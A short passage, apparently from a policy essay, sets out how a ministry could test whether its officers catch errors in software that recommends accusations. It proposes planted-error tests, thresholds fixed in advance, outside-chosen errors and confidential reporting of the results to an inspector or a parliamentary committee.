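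A ministry that accepted Green's burden of proof would run planted-error tests before launch, using the real screen, queue and shift lengths. It would decide beforehand how many missed errors are too many for each type of response, and let outsiders choose some of the errors so that it could not set itself an easy test. If its officers approved 60% of the mistaken accusations, it would have to redesign the review or stop the software from recommending accusations. Security services may object that publishing the results would tell attackers which errors get through. The services could give the details to a parliamentary committee or an inspector general and publish only whether the system met the standard.
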